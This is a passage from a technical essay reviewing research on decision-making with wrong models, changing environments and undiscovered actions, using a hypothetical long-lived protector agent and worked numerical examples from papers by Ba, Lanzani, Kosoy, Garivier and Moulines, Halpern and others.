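A protector could also work with a modest model and replace it when it predicts badly. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that starts with one model for making decisions and keeps a rival in reserve. Each model has unknown parameters, and the agent updates its beliefs about them by Bayes' rule. After each result, the agent calculates the Bayes factor, which is the probability of all the results so far under the rival divided by their probability under the initial model, with each probability averaged over that model's prior. The agent switches to the rival if the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold α, greater than 1, and switches back if it falls below 1/α. Statisticians often treat a factor of 20 as strong evidence.

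This rule would rescue the patient seller of the previous section, who kept alternating between two bad prices, but only if somebody first thought of a suitable rival model. By a rough calculation, a rival that predicted the true average profit of −1.3 at both prices would usually pass a threshold of 20 within a few hundred periods.

Other wrong models survive the test. In Ba's main example, an artist chooses an effort a of 0, 1 or 2, which costs a(a + 0.5). Sales average (a + talent) × demand. The artist's true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so the best effort is 1, which earns 2.5 after costs. The artist is sure of a wrong value for their talent and tries to learn the demand.

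Suppose the artist underestimates their talent as 0. At an effort of 1, sales average 4, so the artist infers a demand of 4 and concludes that an effort of 2 is best. At that effort, sales average 6, so the artist infers a demand of only 3 and concludes that an effort of 1 is best after all. No single level of demand fits both results, so the evidence against the model accumulates until the artist switches to a rival model with the true talent.

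An artist who overestimates their talent as 2 may never switch models. With zero effort, sales average 2, so the artist infers that demand is 1. At that demand, any effort costs more than it brings in, so the artist keeps making no effort and earns 2 per period. The artist's model predicts these sales perfectly, so even the true model can't predict them better.

Whether the artist keeps the wrong model also depends on the prior. Suppose the prior puts probability w on a demand of 1. As long as the artist stays at zero effort, the wrong model gives any sales record at least w times its true probability, so the true model's Bayes factor can't exceed 1/w. With a threshold of 20, a prior probability above 5 per cent is enough to keep the artist from switching to the true model.

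Ba proves that this pattern is general. For a suitable prior, a wrong model can survive against every rival, including the truth, if and only if an agent using it has some chance of settling permanently on actions whose results it predicts perfectly. A model with no such actions eventually loses even to a slightly corrected version of itself. This holds at every threshold above 1, and Ba reports that the main results also hold for agents that care about the future. Lowering the threshold makes it easier for the agent to abandon a wrong model, but noise can then make it abandon a correct one. A wrong model that is simple and extreme may even outlast the correct one, because the correct model has to spread its prior over more possibilities.

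For a protector, the worst case is a hazard that leaves no trace until it strikes. Suppose its current model rules out a catastrophe, while a correct rival model gives that catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, and the two agree about everything else. Each quiet year multiplies the rival's Bayes factor by 0.999, so the test increasingly favours the wrong model. A protector that started with the rival would abandon it after about 3,000 quiet years if it switched once the Bayes factor against the rival reached 20. The first catastrophe would make the Bayes factor infinite in the rival's favour, but by then it might be too late to switch.

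### Letting several models compete

*Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) describes an evolutionary process in which models spread according to how much their users earn instead of how well they fit the data. Each generation of agents learns from the previous generation's actions and outcomes. A small group then adopts a model that allows for more possibilities.

The newcomers can overturn an error in two ways. If their model explains the data better and leads them to a better action, it spreads. Even if they earn no more than anyone else, their unusual actions may produce evidence that shows users of the old model how to do better. A protector could imitate this by letting copies of itself with different models run small trials and share the results.

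However, a wider model that fits better but is still wrong can lead its users to overcorrect and choose a worse action than the original one. Relaxing one false assumption while keeping another may therefore be worse than keeping both. Fudenberg and Lanzani also cite an experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel in which people adjusted their models slightly when they saw evidence they couldn't explain, but usually didn't reach the correct model. A superintelligence would presumably search more widely than these people did.

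In their model, an error survives every such change if people who hold it correctly predict the results of everyone's current actions. A wider model then can't explain those results any better, even if everyone is wrong about actions that nobody takes. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that such errors are more likely to last in a closed, homogeneous group. When people share a model but have different preferences, they choose different actions and so produce more varied evidence. By the same reasoning, a thousand identical copies of a protector would do little to guard against a mistake they all share.

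### Becoming cautious when models fail

The approaches so far try to find a better model. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, has the agent act more cautiously when its models fit badly. The agent updates its beliefs about its models by Bayes' rule but doesn't take any of them literally. It scores an action under a model q by the lowest value, over all alternative probability distributions p, of

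E[payoff under p] + R(p, q)/λ.

R(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, so alternatives far from the model count for less. The agent then averages these scores over its models. The number λ measures how worried the agent is that its models are wrong. When λ is close to zero, the agent trusts its models, and as λ grows, it prepares for worse alternatives. Lanzani makes λ proportional to how much better, per observation, a flexible statistical description fits the record than the agent's best model does.

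In Lanzani's simplest example, an agent can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails or stay out. It thinks the chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.4, but the true chance is 0.6. The data favour 0.4, which is closer to the truth in divergence. An ordinary Bayesian therefore bets on tails forever, expecting to gain 0.2 per toss but losing 0.2 on average, when staying out would guarantee 0.

Lanzani's agent also comes to believe in 0.4, but it notices the poor fit. The divergence of the truth from this model is about 0.081 per toss, so λ settles at 0.081/c, where c is a constant that sets how tolerant the agent is. Under the 0.4 model, the score of betting on tails is

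−(1/λ) ln(0.6e^(−λ) + 0.4e^λ),

which is negative when λ exceeds ln 1.5, or about 0.405. With c below 0.2, the agent therefore stays out. It has not found the right model, but it has stopped losing.

Lanzani proves that, with c suited to the problem, an agent using this rule gets a long-run average payoff at least about as high as the best it could guarantee against every possible outcome, and does nearly as well as possible if one of its models is nearly right. Rules that are always much more tolerant, or always much less, fail in some problems. The proof assumes that one model fits best whatever the agent does. This excludes bandit problems, but Lanzani reports that sufficiently patient agents do well in those too.

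A protector's caution fades when its models fit well, which is a weakness. Lanzani uses this loss of caution to explain cycles in monetary policy. A central bank follows a conservative policy whose effects its models explain, grows more confident and tries an aggressive policy. When the models fail to explain the results, it retreats. A protector might do the same with a risky technology, and a long quiet period would encourage it to try. The first guarantee also offers no protection if every available defence could fail completely, because the best payoff the protector can then guarantee is the payoff from complete failure.

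### Models that leave some things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing since 2020, builds caution into the agent's hypotheses. For each action, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes instead of a single one, and the agent judges the action by the worst distribution in the set. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that a realistic agent can't hold an exact model of the physical world, because the world is computationally far more complex than the agent, but that it can still learn a partial description. One of their examples is a household robot that models objects precisely but treats human behaviour as a range of possibilities.

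Suppose a protector must choose between a specialized and a general defence against engineered viruses. It knows how well each works against familiar attacks and can estimate how well each works against unfamiliar ones. It can't predict how common unfamiliar attacks will be, but assumes they will never exceed a certain share of all attacks.

| Defence | Familiar attacks stopped | Unfamiliar attacks stopped | Worst case with up to 30% unfamiliar | Worst case with up to 10% unfamiliar |
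|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| General | 80% | 70% | 77% | 79% |

If the share may be as high as 30 per cent, the general defence has the best worst case, which makes it the maximin choice. A Bayesian who considered every share from 0 to 30 per cent equally likely would choose the specialized defence, expecting it to stop about 84 per cent of attacks, compared with 78.5 per cent for the general one. The Bayesian does better on average if that prior is right, but the maximin protector stops at least 77 per cent on average even if an enemy adjusts the mix of attacks in response to its past choices.

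An infra-Bayesian agent can also learn which of its hypotheses hold, so it doesn't have to remain as cautious as its most pessimistic hypothesis would require. If unfamiliar attacks never exceed 10 per cent, both assumptions in the table are true. Appel and Kosoy show that an agent with low regret on all its hypotheses does about as well as the best guarantee given by any true hypothesis, which here is 87.5 per cent.

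Recent work has improved the bounds on how fast such agents learn. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved regret bounds for bandits of this kind. Appel and Kosoy improve the bounds for an important class of these bandits and also cover robust Markov decision processes that restart after each episode. In both cases the bound on regret grows roughly as the square root of T, the number of rounds or episodes, while an earlier bound for the second case grew as T to the power 2/3. With a thousand times as many episodes, the new bound grows by a factor of about 32 and the old one by 100. But the new algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could do as well in the second case.

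These guarantees require the world to stay within at least one of the agent's hypotheses, which is a demanding condition. In the virus example, the protector needs a limit on how common unfamiliar attacks will be, and a figure for how well each defence stops them, before it knows what those attacks are. If it allows for every possibility, every defence has a worst case of zero and the maximin rule gives it no reason to prefer one over another. The guarantees also rely on episodes that restart, which are a poor model of extinction.

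### Wrong models that do no harm

A protector may not need a true model, or even a cautious rule, if its errors never change what it does. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) work out when this happens in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*. In their example, two arms give rewards of 20 and 3. The agent wrongly assumes that the first arm's reward is three times the second's, so it estimates a single number θ and predicts rewards of 3θ and θ. Data from the first arm alone give an estimate of about 6.7 for θ, and data from the second alone give 3. Any mixture gives an estimate in between, so the agent always prefers the first arm, which is the better one.

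The error can be large. If the arms pay 20 and 18, every value of θ mispredicts at least one reward by 8.5 or more, over four times the difference between the arms. The agent still prefers the better arm every time. But if the arms pay 18 and 20, the estimate of θ lies between 6 and 20 no matter how often the agent tests the second arm, so the agent prefers the first and loses 2 per round.

An error is therefore harmless if the best-fitting model ranks the truly best action first for every possible mixture of data. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that, under this condition, two standard algorithms have regret that grows no faster than √T. One tries a random action with probability 1/√t in round t, and the other uses upper confidence bounds. Banerjee and Gopalan find similar conditions for problems where the best action depends on circumstances, and for MDPs. Without such a condition, regret can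 grow in proportion to T.

These results help explain why learners with crude models often perform well. They would be less useful to a protector trying to tell whether its own errors were harmless, because checking the condition requires knowing the true reward of every defence. A protector that knew those rewards would no longer need the model.

Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, find that a predictor's worst-case regret is about the same whether or not the truth is among its hypotheses, because regret depends mainly on how rich the hypothesis class is. They measure loss by the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because they measure regret against the best hypothesis in the class, which may itself be poor.

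The difference appears in the previous section's example, where the agent came to believe that a fair coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. If the agent starts with equal weights on its four hypotheses and predicts with their weighted average, its total loss never exceeds that of the best hypothesis by more than ln 4, or about 1.4. Over 10,000 tosses, however, predicting heads with probability 0.6 instead of the true 0.5 adds about 204 to the total loss on average. The agent therefore has almost no regret relative to its best hypothesis, even though it never learns that the coin is fair.

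### Hazards that give no warning

Some hazards may produce no near misses or strange measurements before they strike. Model testing and evolutionary selection can't respond to such hazards in time, because they need evidence that distinguishes one model from another. Lanzani's rule also depends on warning signs, because it makes the agent less cautious when its models fit the data well.

Solomonoff induction gives the hazard some probability before any warning, but it needs evidence to raise that probability much above the prior. An infra-Bayesian protector can prepare for the hazard without a warning if its sets of possibilities already allow for it and at least one of its defences would work. A protector whose model is wrong in a harmless way doesn't need a warning, but it can't tell beforehand that the error is harmless.

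## Does a changing world keep the agent exploring?

The optimists' theorems mostly assume that the average reward of an option changes only when the agent uses it, if it changes at all. This would not hold over thousands of years. Pathogens evolve, attackers learn, and a defence that was useless a century ago may now be the best one available. Algorithms designed for nonstationary environments give old evidence less weight. This keeps an agent testing, which might help a protector avoid competency traps, but it sacrifices a good deal of reward, and in some changing worlds the optimal policy is to test less.

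### How old evidence misleads

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) describes a 10,000-round test of UCB1 with three options, which began with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The third option's probability jumped to 0.9 in round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 in round 5,000. UCB1 found the improvement quickly because it had tried the third option so little that the option's exploration bonus was still large. After the probability fell, UCB1 took a very long time to return to the first option.

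Simple averaging explains the delay. If an option has run for 2,000 rounds at a success rate of 0.9, it has to run for another 8,000 at 0.4 before its overall average falls to 0.5. A long record of success can therefore hide that a defence has stopped working.

### Ways of forgetting

The obvious remedy is for the agent to forget old results. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) lists the prominent methods, which are to restart the learning algorithm from time to time, give old results less weight, or use only the results from a recent window.

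In the sliding-window algorithm of Garivier and Moulines, the agent computes each option's average and bonus from the last τ rounds. If it hasn't tried an option in that time, the option's count is zero and its bonus is infinite, so the agent has to try it again. An earlier discounting algorithm by Kocsis and Szepesvári, which Garivier and Moulines also analyse, multiplies the weight of every past result by a number slightly below 1 each round, so a neglected option's bonus keeps growing until the agent tries it again.

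An agent like this can't settle into a habit permanently. The student guessing digits of π explored forever because there was always more to learn, but this agent keeps exploring because what it has learned goes out of date. For a million rounds with one change, the formula of Garivier and Moulines gives a window of about 7,400 rounds. If a neglected option is worse by 0.4, their analysis limits the agent to about 110 tests of it per window, or 1.5 per cent of its rounds for as long as it runs. The corresponding limit for UCB1 in a fixed world is about 690 tests in the whole million rounds.

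But a window also discards evidence that a protector needs. If each round is a day, 7,400 rounds is about 20 years. A danger that strikes once a century on average would be missing from a 20-year record about four fifths of the time.

Change detection avoids some of this waste. The agent keeps all its evidence until a statistical test signals a change, then starts afresh. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) points out that existing methods usually assume changes are large enough and far enough apart to detect. When they aren't, missing one change makes the next harder to detect. Suppose an average is 0 for some period, then 1 for an equally long period, and the agent misses the change. Its reference average is now 0.5, so a further move to 0.5 looks like no change.

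The algorithm that Gafni and colleagues propose reacts quickly to large changes and ignores those too small or too brief to matter much. The only parameter it requires is the noise level of the observations. Its total squared error grows roughly in proportion to the number of changes times the logarithm of T, which is close to the best possible. However, the learner in their model receives an observation every round whatever it does, while a protector sees results only from the defences it uses.

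Small changes can also matter a great deal to a protector. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, an agent that observed only catastrophes would need about 2,100 years of records, on average, before the evidence favoured the higher risk by 20 to 1.

| Method | Treatment of old results | What the designer usually has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts at fixed intervals | Discards them all at each restart | The horizon and a limit on total change |
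| Discounting | Gives them less weight every round | The horizon and the number of changes |
| Sliding window | Drops those older than the window | The horizon and the number of changes |
| Change detection | Keeps them until an alarm | A minimum size of change and a minimum time between changes |

An agent that doesn't know the horizon can assume a short one and double its estimate each time that horizon runs out. But it still needs to know how quickly changes accumulate, and nobody could tell a protector that in advance.

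### The price of change

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how well any such method can do. They take the largest change in any option's average reward in each round and assume that these changes add up to no more than V over T rounds. A limit of V = 1 allows one jump from 0 to 1 or a hundred steps of 0.01. They measure regret against a clairvoyant who picks the best option in every round.

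If we ignore constants and the number of options, every algorithm has a regret of at least V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) in some world within the limit. Besbes and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly achieves this. With T = 1,000,000 and V = 1, the bound is 10,000. In a fixed world, the best achievable regret is about √T, or 1,000. The √T figure is higher than the logarithmic regret described earlier because it allows for the gap between options that is hardest to detect, while the logarithmic result holds the gap fixed as T grows.

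The proof constructs worlds that are as hard as possible to learn. With these numbers, the million rounds fall into 100 batches of 10,000. In each batch, one option chosen at random gives an average reward of 0.51 and the others give 0.50. The agent needs about 10,000 trials to tell 0.51 from 0.50, so by the time it could know which option is better, a new batch has begun. It loses about 0.01 per round, or about 10,000 in total.

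The same batch length is a good interval for restarts. The agent loses about √10,000 = 100 units of reward per batch by learning afresh, or 10,000 in total. It loses up to about 10,000 × V, another 10,000, to changes within batches. With longer batches it would lose less to learning but would rely more on outdated evidence.

A protector would probably face change that never stops. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the best achievable regret. With V = 0.001T, the formula gives a regret of 0.1T, or about 0.1 per round forever. The optimists' promise that a patient learner eventually does almost as well as possible then fails, because the agent's average reward stays below that of the best options however long it explores.

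The kind of change matters as well as the amount. In *Chasing Demand*, Keskin and Zeevi study a seller whose customers' demand shifts over time, and prove that gradual shifts are worse for the seller than sudden ones. A sudden shift can make all the seller's data worthless at once, but the seller can detect it and start again, whereas a gradual shift may be practically undetectable and still lose a lot of revenue. By the same logic, a protector might lose more from the slow decay of a defence than from an abrupt failure, provided that it survives the failure.

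### Improvements that go unseen

A protector may notice when the defence it uses gets worse, but it can't notice that a defence it has stopped using has become better. Garivier and Moulines derive a trade-off from this. Ignoring constants, an agent with regret R over T rounds in a fixed world has regret of at least T/R in some world where a neglected option becomes the best for a while.

Over a million rounds, an agent whose regret in a fixed world is only 100 therefore risks a regret of about 10,000 if the world changes. An agent with equal regret in both cases must accept about 1,000 in each. UCB1's regret in a fixed world is logarithmic, so it risks a regret of about T/ln T, or 72,000, if the world changes. By its millionth choice, the protector in an earlier example tested a neglected defence only about once every 56 years, so it could miss an improvement in that defence for nearly that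 long.

Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that the difficulty remains even without noise, when a single test of an option reveals its current reward exactly. Suppose the standing defence yields 0.5 and a neglected one yields 0.3, but the neglected one may jump to 0.7 at some unknown time. Until it tests the neglected defence, the agent has the same records whether or not the jump has happened, so it can't test more often when the jump has made testing worthwhile.

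If the agent tests at random about 1,000 times in a million rounds, it loses 200 to testing when nothing changes. When the jump happens, the agent takes about 1,000 rounds to notice and loses roughly another 200. With only 14 tests, it loses about 3 in a fixed world, but it takes some 71,000 rounds to notice the jump and loses about 14,000. Zhang proves that, for this family of worlds, no policy can improve on this kind of trade-off by more than a constant factor.

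The trade-off would be easier to manage if the designer could guarantee a limit on future change, because without one the agent can never safely discard an option. In the noiseless case, an agent that knows total change will not exceed B can look at each option once and permanently discard any that is more than 2B below the best. With B = 0.1, for example, an option at 0.6 can never catch up with one at 0.9.

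Zhang also proves that no single policy can do as well in every world as policies that know the limit on change in advance. For any single policy, there is a world where its regret is larger by a factor of at least a constant times (T/A)^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds and A is the number of options. For two options and a million rounds, the fourth root is about 27. But the constant in the proof is 1/128, so the guaranteed factor exceeds 1 only when there are more than about 270 million rounds per option. The trade-off between testing and delay is more informative than this bound for a protector's practical decisions.

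### When an optimal agent stops testing

These bounds describe the worst case. A Bayes-optimal agent that knows the rule by which the world changes can work out how long new information will stay useful.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which what an agent learns by exploring is rarely useful for long. In each round, the agent tosses one of two coins and earns a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and after each round there is a 99 per cent chance that it is replaced with a new coin, again equally likely to be either kind. One toss reveals which kind the second coin is, but that coin will almost certainly be replaced before the next round. The optimal agent therefore never tosses it and earns an average of 99 cents per round. Thompson sampling tosses it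 nearly half the time and earns an average of at most 75 cents.

They propose an alternative called predictive sampling, which explores an option only to the extent that its future rewards would help estimate its current one. Knowing the result of the second coin's next toss would move the estimate for the current toss only from 0.5 to 0.505 or 0.495. Both are far below 0.99, so the algorithm stays with the first coin.

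The coins change almost every round, but an optimal agent can also stop testing when change is slow. Suppose a standing defence always yields 0.6, while a neglected one yields 1 in favourable conditions and 0 otherwise. One trial reveals the current conditions. Favourable conditions end with probability 1/100 per period, and the agent knows how often they return. After a failed trial, it believes that conditions are almost certainly unfavourable. As time passes, the probability it assigns to favourable conditions rises towards their long-run share of periods. This improves on Rothschild's seller, whose opinion of an abandoned price never changed.

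With γ = 0.99, a successful trial gains 0.4 at once and about 19.4 from later periods, as the protector keeps using the defence until it fails. A failed trial loses 0.6. Testing is therefore worthwhile if the probability of favourable conditions is above 0.6/20.4, or about 3 per cent. After a failure, the protector's estimate of that probability gets that high only if favourable conditions return within about 3,300 periods on average. If they take longer to return, one failure ends the testing forever, even though the protector knows that the defence will work again one day.

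More patience helps only a little. As γ approaches 1, the limit rises to no more than about 6,600 periods, because each favourable spell lasts only about 100. Faster change makes testing less attractive. If favourable conditions end with probability 0.3 per period, they must hold more than about 45 per cent of the time in the long run before a protector with γ = 0.99 will test. The protector loses little by giving up, however. If favourable conditions take 7,000 periods to return, they hold only 1.4 per cent of the time, and looking for them would lose more than it gained.

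Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, study a monopolist who maximizes profits over an infinite horizon while facing an unknown demand curve that changes at random. The optimal policy falls into one of two regimes, depending on the discount rate and on how often demand changes. In one, the monopolist experiments heavily and tracks the current demand curve well. In the other, the monopolist experiments moderately, tracks demand poorly, and eventually uses only part of the range of possible actions. The optimal policy jumps between these regimes instead of changing smoothly, so a small difference in patience or in the rate of change could decide whether an agent keeps exploring its full range.

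Slow change doesn't restore full learning either. In *Learning about Variable Demand in the Long Run* (Rustichini and Wolinsky, 1992), a monopolist's optimal policy differs from an informed monopolist's with a probability that stays well above zero, even when demand hardly ever changes. This is true for any discount factor below 1. Keskin and Zeevi note that the sellers in both of these models know the rule by which demand changes. Incomplete learning can therefore persist in a changing world even when the agent knows how the world changes.

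### Why faster change can favour exploitation

In *Chasing a Moving Target*, Posen and Levinthal (2012) tested whether an organization should explore more when its surroundings change faster. They simulated 25,000 organizations, each choosing among ten options for 500 periods. Each option had a fixed chance of success, drawn at random with an average of one half, and a choice earned 1 point for a success and lost 1 for a failure. Equal numbers of organizations followed each of five strategies, which ranged from always choosing the option that looked best to switching options about every second period.

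In a stable world, a moderate strategy did best, averaging 280 points, which corresponds to a success rate of 78 per cent. Posen and Levinthal then added shocks, with a probability of up to 32 per cent per period. Each shock gave every option a 50 per cent chance of getting a new success rate.

The best amount of exploration rose until shocks occurred in about 1 per cent of periods, then mostly fell. Change makes existing knowledge less valuable, which is a reason to explore, but it also shortens the useful life of new knowledge. At a shock rate of 1 per cent, an option keeps its success rate for 200 periods on average. At 8 per cent, the average is only 25 periods, hardly long enough to try each of the ten options two or three times. On a scale where random beliefs score about 0 and perfect ones score 1, the organizations' knowledge after 400 periods was 0.59 without shocks and 0.44 at a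 shock rate of 8 per cent. At the highest rates, the choice of strategy hardly mattered.

Change did make organizations switch between options more often, because it narrowed the differences between their estimates of those options. At a shock rate of 8 per cent, these differences shrank by nearly a third, so an organization switched more even though its strategy was no more exploratory. Posen and Levinthal regard this as a bias towards action, because the extra switching happens whether or not it is worthwhile.

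Their example is the American car industry after 2007, when oil prices rose sharply. General Motors moved resources into the Volt, an electric car, while Ford focused more on improving its existing engines and designs. By the time the Volt went on sale in 2010, oil had become cheaper and the car no longer made economic sense. Posen and Levinthal concede that later rises in fuel prices might still justify the investment, so the case illustrates their argument but doesn't prove it.

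The simulated organizations were also far from ideal learners. They didn't know that their world was changing, and they gave a result from period 1 as much weight as one from period 499, so the simulation alone would be weak evidence about a protector. But the coin example leads to the same conclusion for an optimal agent that fully understands how its world changes. *Market Experimentation in a Dynamic Differentiated-Goods Duopoly* (Keller and Rady, 1998) also found that two competing firms are most likely to experiment when their market changes fairly often, but not too often.

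The right balance between exploring and exploiting also depends on what an organization already knows. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt March's simulation of a stable world, where organizations had done best when members adopted accepted beliefs slowly. When members started with far fewer correct beliefs, faster adoption did better. A guardian therefore couldn't rely on a rule such as "explore more when in doubt".

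### Foreseen change and new kinds of hazard

All these methods handle kinds of change that the designer foresaw. The designer may not know when an option's reward will change, or by how much, but does know what the options are.

Some foreseen changes repeat. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (2026) considers a world that keeps returning to a small number of regimes, so that an agent can reuse what it learned the last time. The paper's lower bound on regret is the larger of two terms. The first, for noticing changes, grows with the number of changes. The second, for learning the regimes, grows as √(MT), where M is the number of regimes and T is the number of rounds, no matter how often the regimes recur. With four regimes and a million rounds, the second term is about 2,000, ignoring constants. The first term is larger once there are many more than √T changes, or 1,000 here. A protector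 that faced recurring types of epidemic could benefit from remembering what it had learned about each type, which a sliding window would have erased.

Some of these methods can also respond to a hazard that nobody has conceived of. A change detector works without a hypothesis about why a defence is failing. If an unknown disease gradually raises losses, the detector can trigger an alarm, and the agent will test its options again. The overconfident worker and the misled buyer in earlier examples had no such alarm, and they explained every result within their own models.

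But the agent can choose only among the options on its list. Suppose a new hazard lowers the yield of every known defence from 0.9 to 0. The best available option then also yields 0, so the agent incurs no further regret whatever it does, and it meets its guarantee without protecting anyone.

The limit V is no safeguard either, because somebody has to set it without knowing the future. A designer could estimate it from records of the past thousand years, but those would include only the kinds of hazard that had already appeared.

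## Can an agent search for what it has not conceived?

Every method in the previous section chooses from a fixed list of options. An agent that suspects its list is incomplete could treat looking for more options as another option and set aside time for it. People routinely do this, as when a mathematician stuck on a proof spends a week looking for a new technique without knowing what it will be.

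Halpern and colleagues built a formal model of such a search, the MDP with unawareness, and worked out when it can succeed.

### An action that reveals other actions

In their model, the agent starts out aware of only some of the actions open to it, but can also choose a special action called "explore". Exploring doesn't change the state, but it may make the agent aware of a new action, which it can then try like any other. In chess, exploring would be thinking, which uses up time on the clock.

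The chance that an attempt succeeds is D(j, t), where j is the number of actions still to be found and t − 1 earlier attempts have failed. How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it as they rule out places. Random testing of a large space has about the same chance of success each time. In the search for a proof, the chance falls, because each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists.

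The theorem depends mainly on D(1, t), the chance of success when one action remains. The probability that the first t attempts all fail is

(1 − D(1,1)) × (1 − D(1,2)) × … × (1 − D(1,t)).

If D(1, t) is always below 1 and the sum D(1,1) + D(1,2) + … is finite, this product never falls below some positive number, so the agent may search forever and find nothing. Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then guarantee near-optimal play if the missing action would yield more reward than anything the agent knows. If the sum is infinite, the product shrinks to zero, and an algorithm they call URMAX learns to play near-optimally.

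| Chance of discovery on attempt t | Found within 9 attempts | Found within 99 | Found within 999 | Attempts needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t+1)² | 45% | 49.5% | 49.95% | Never reached |
| 1/(t+1) | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99 |
| Always 1% | 8.6% | 63% | 99.996% | 459 |

If the t-th attempt to discover the missing action succeeds with probability 1/(t+1)², the agent has only a one-half chance of ever finding it, even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward that action gives. If the known action gives a reward of 10 and the missing one gives 12, no algorithm can achieve an expected average reward above 11.

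If the chance of finding the action on attempt t is 1/(t+1), the agent is certain to find it eventually, but the average number of attempts is infinite because very long searches are common enough to dominate the average.

Even with an infinite sum, discovery can take too long to be useful. Suppose D falls so that the chance of having found nothing after t attempts is ln 2 / ln(t + 2). The sum is infinite, and two attempts give an even chance of success, but a 90 per cent chance takes 1,022 attempts and a 99 per cent chance takes about 10³⁰. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) states that an agent can learn to play near-optimally in polynomial time if and only if the sum of D over the first T attempts grows at least as fast as a constant times ln T.

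### How URMAX decides when to stop looking

URMAX extends RMAX, an algorithm that treats everything unknown as maximally rewarding. In each state, URMAX explores until the chances of discovery add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the allowed probability of failure. It then stops exploring there by setting the reward for doing so to minus infinity. The probability that it has missed an action in that state is then at most δ/(4N).

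With one state and δ = 0.05, the agent can safely stop only when the chances add up to about 4.38. This takes 439 fruitless attempts if the chance is a constant 1 per cent, or 121 if it is 1/(t+1). If it is 1/(t+1)², the sum never exceeds 0.65, so the agent can never safely stop.

URMAX doesn't need to be given the number of states or actions, or the maximum reward. It starts with low guesses for these and keeps raising them forever. Each increase also raises the amount of exploration required, so the agent keeps returning to exploration. Between rounds of exploration, it follows the best policy found so far for long enough to keep its average reward high.

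A protector in a competency trap would need to keep looking for defences it has not yet conceived, even when its present ones work well, and it would need a rule for how much time to spend looking.

### Does the theorem carry over to hazards?

The theorem is about undiscovered actions, but a hazard is something that happens to the agent. Halpern and colleagues regard undiscovered states as a minor difficulty, because an agent that enters a new one can simply add it to its list. But a protector that learns about a hazard this way has already been struck by it.

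*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* studies an agent that can come across states it didn't know existed. The agent first values a new state at the average of the states it knows, then corrects this with experience. The bound on its regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as it does for agents that know every state from the start. But unawareness can make the bound much larger. With ten steps per episode, 100 states and ten actions, it adds a term about ten times the usual leading one, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof also assumes a "homeland condition", under which undiscovered states are very unlikely to be worth more than the average known state. Catastrophes would easily meet this condition, since they are worth less than average. However, each episode restarts from the same safe state, so the agent can learn from any number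 of catastrophes.

Thinking and harmless research are a better way to discover hazards, and the product formula holds for them too. If the protector has not conceived of a dangerous possibility, and each study has some chance of revealing it, the same sums determine whether the protector will ever think of it. This is an inference from the theorem, not part of it. Even after conceiving of a hazard, the protector may need a second search to find a defence.

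The model also assumes that exploring is harmless. Rong and colleagues applied it to a humanoid robot learning to walk, and they count an action as useful only if it neither destroys the robot nor leaves it uncontrollable. Their robot can become aware of an action by simulating it, so the search never involves a fatal fall. A protector could rely on this method only if its simulations included the danger.

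The greatest difficulty is that URMAX receives D as an input. A designer can work out D for some searches. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a helicopter whose possible control movements form a finite space, so random testing has a constant chance of success and the sum is infinite. Random search through texts could arguably meet the same condition, since a text can describe any hazard or defence. There are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters, counting only letters and spaces. If one described the missing defence, random search would eventually find it and the theorem would hold, but no civilization would last long enough to benefit. A protector would have to search far more cleverly, and then nobody could calculate its D.

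The protector also could not learn D from failed searches. Suppose an idea remains to be found and 99 searches have missed it. The probability of 99 failures is 50.5 per cent if the chance of discovery on search t is 1/(t+1)², and 37 per cent if the chance is always 1 per cent, so the failures barely help to distinguish the two cases. Yet in the first case the protector now has about a 1 per cent chance of ever finding the idea, while in the second it is certain to find it eventually.

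Knowing how many actions could be hidden would help an agent interpret a failed search. Halpern and colleagues describe a world in which actions are harder to find the more of them are hidden. The chance of finding one on attempt t when j are hidden is D(j, t) = 1/(t + j). If the agent knows that at most ten are hidden, then after 990 failed attempts it can be 99 per cent confident that none is left. Without that limit, 8,910 actions could be hidden, and the agent would then have a 90 per cent chance of failing 990 times in a row.

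### Putting a value on surprise

Even with a good way of searching, a protector needs a reason to spend resources on it. An ordinary Bayesian agent sees none, because it expects nothing outside its hypotheses. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, describe an "introspectively unaware" agent that knows its models may be incomplete but not what they leave out. It gives each action a a probability ξ(a) of producing something inexplicable, and it gives such a surprise a value v*, its best guess at what a change of worldview would be worth. The value of the action is then

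ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (value according to its present models).

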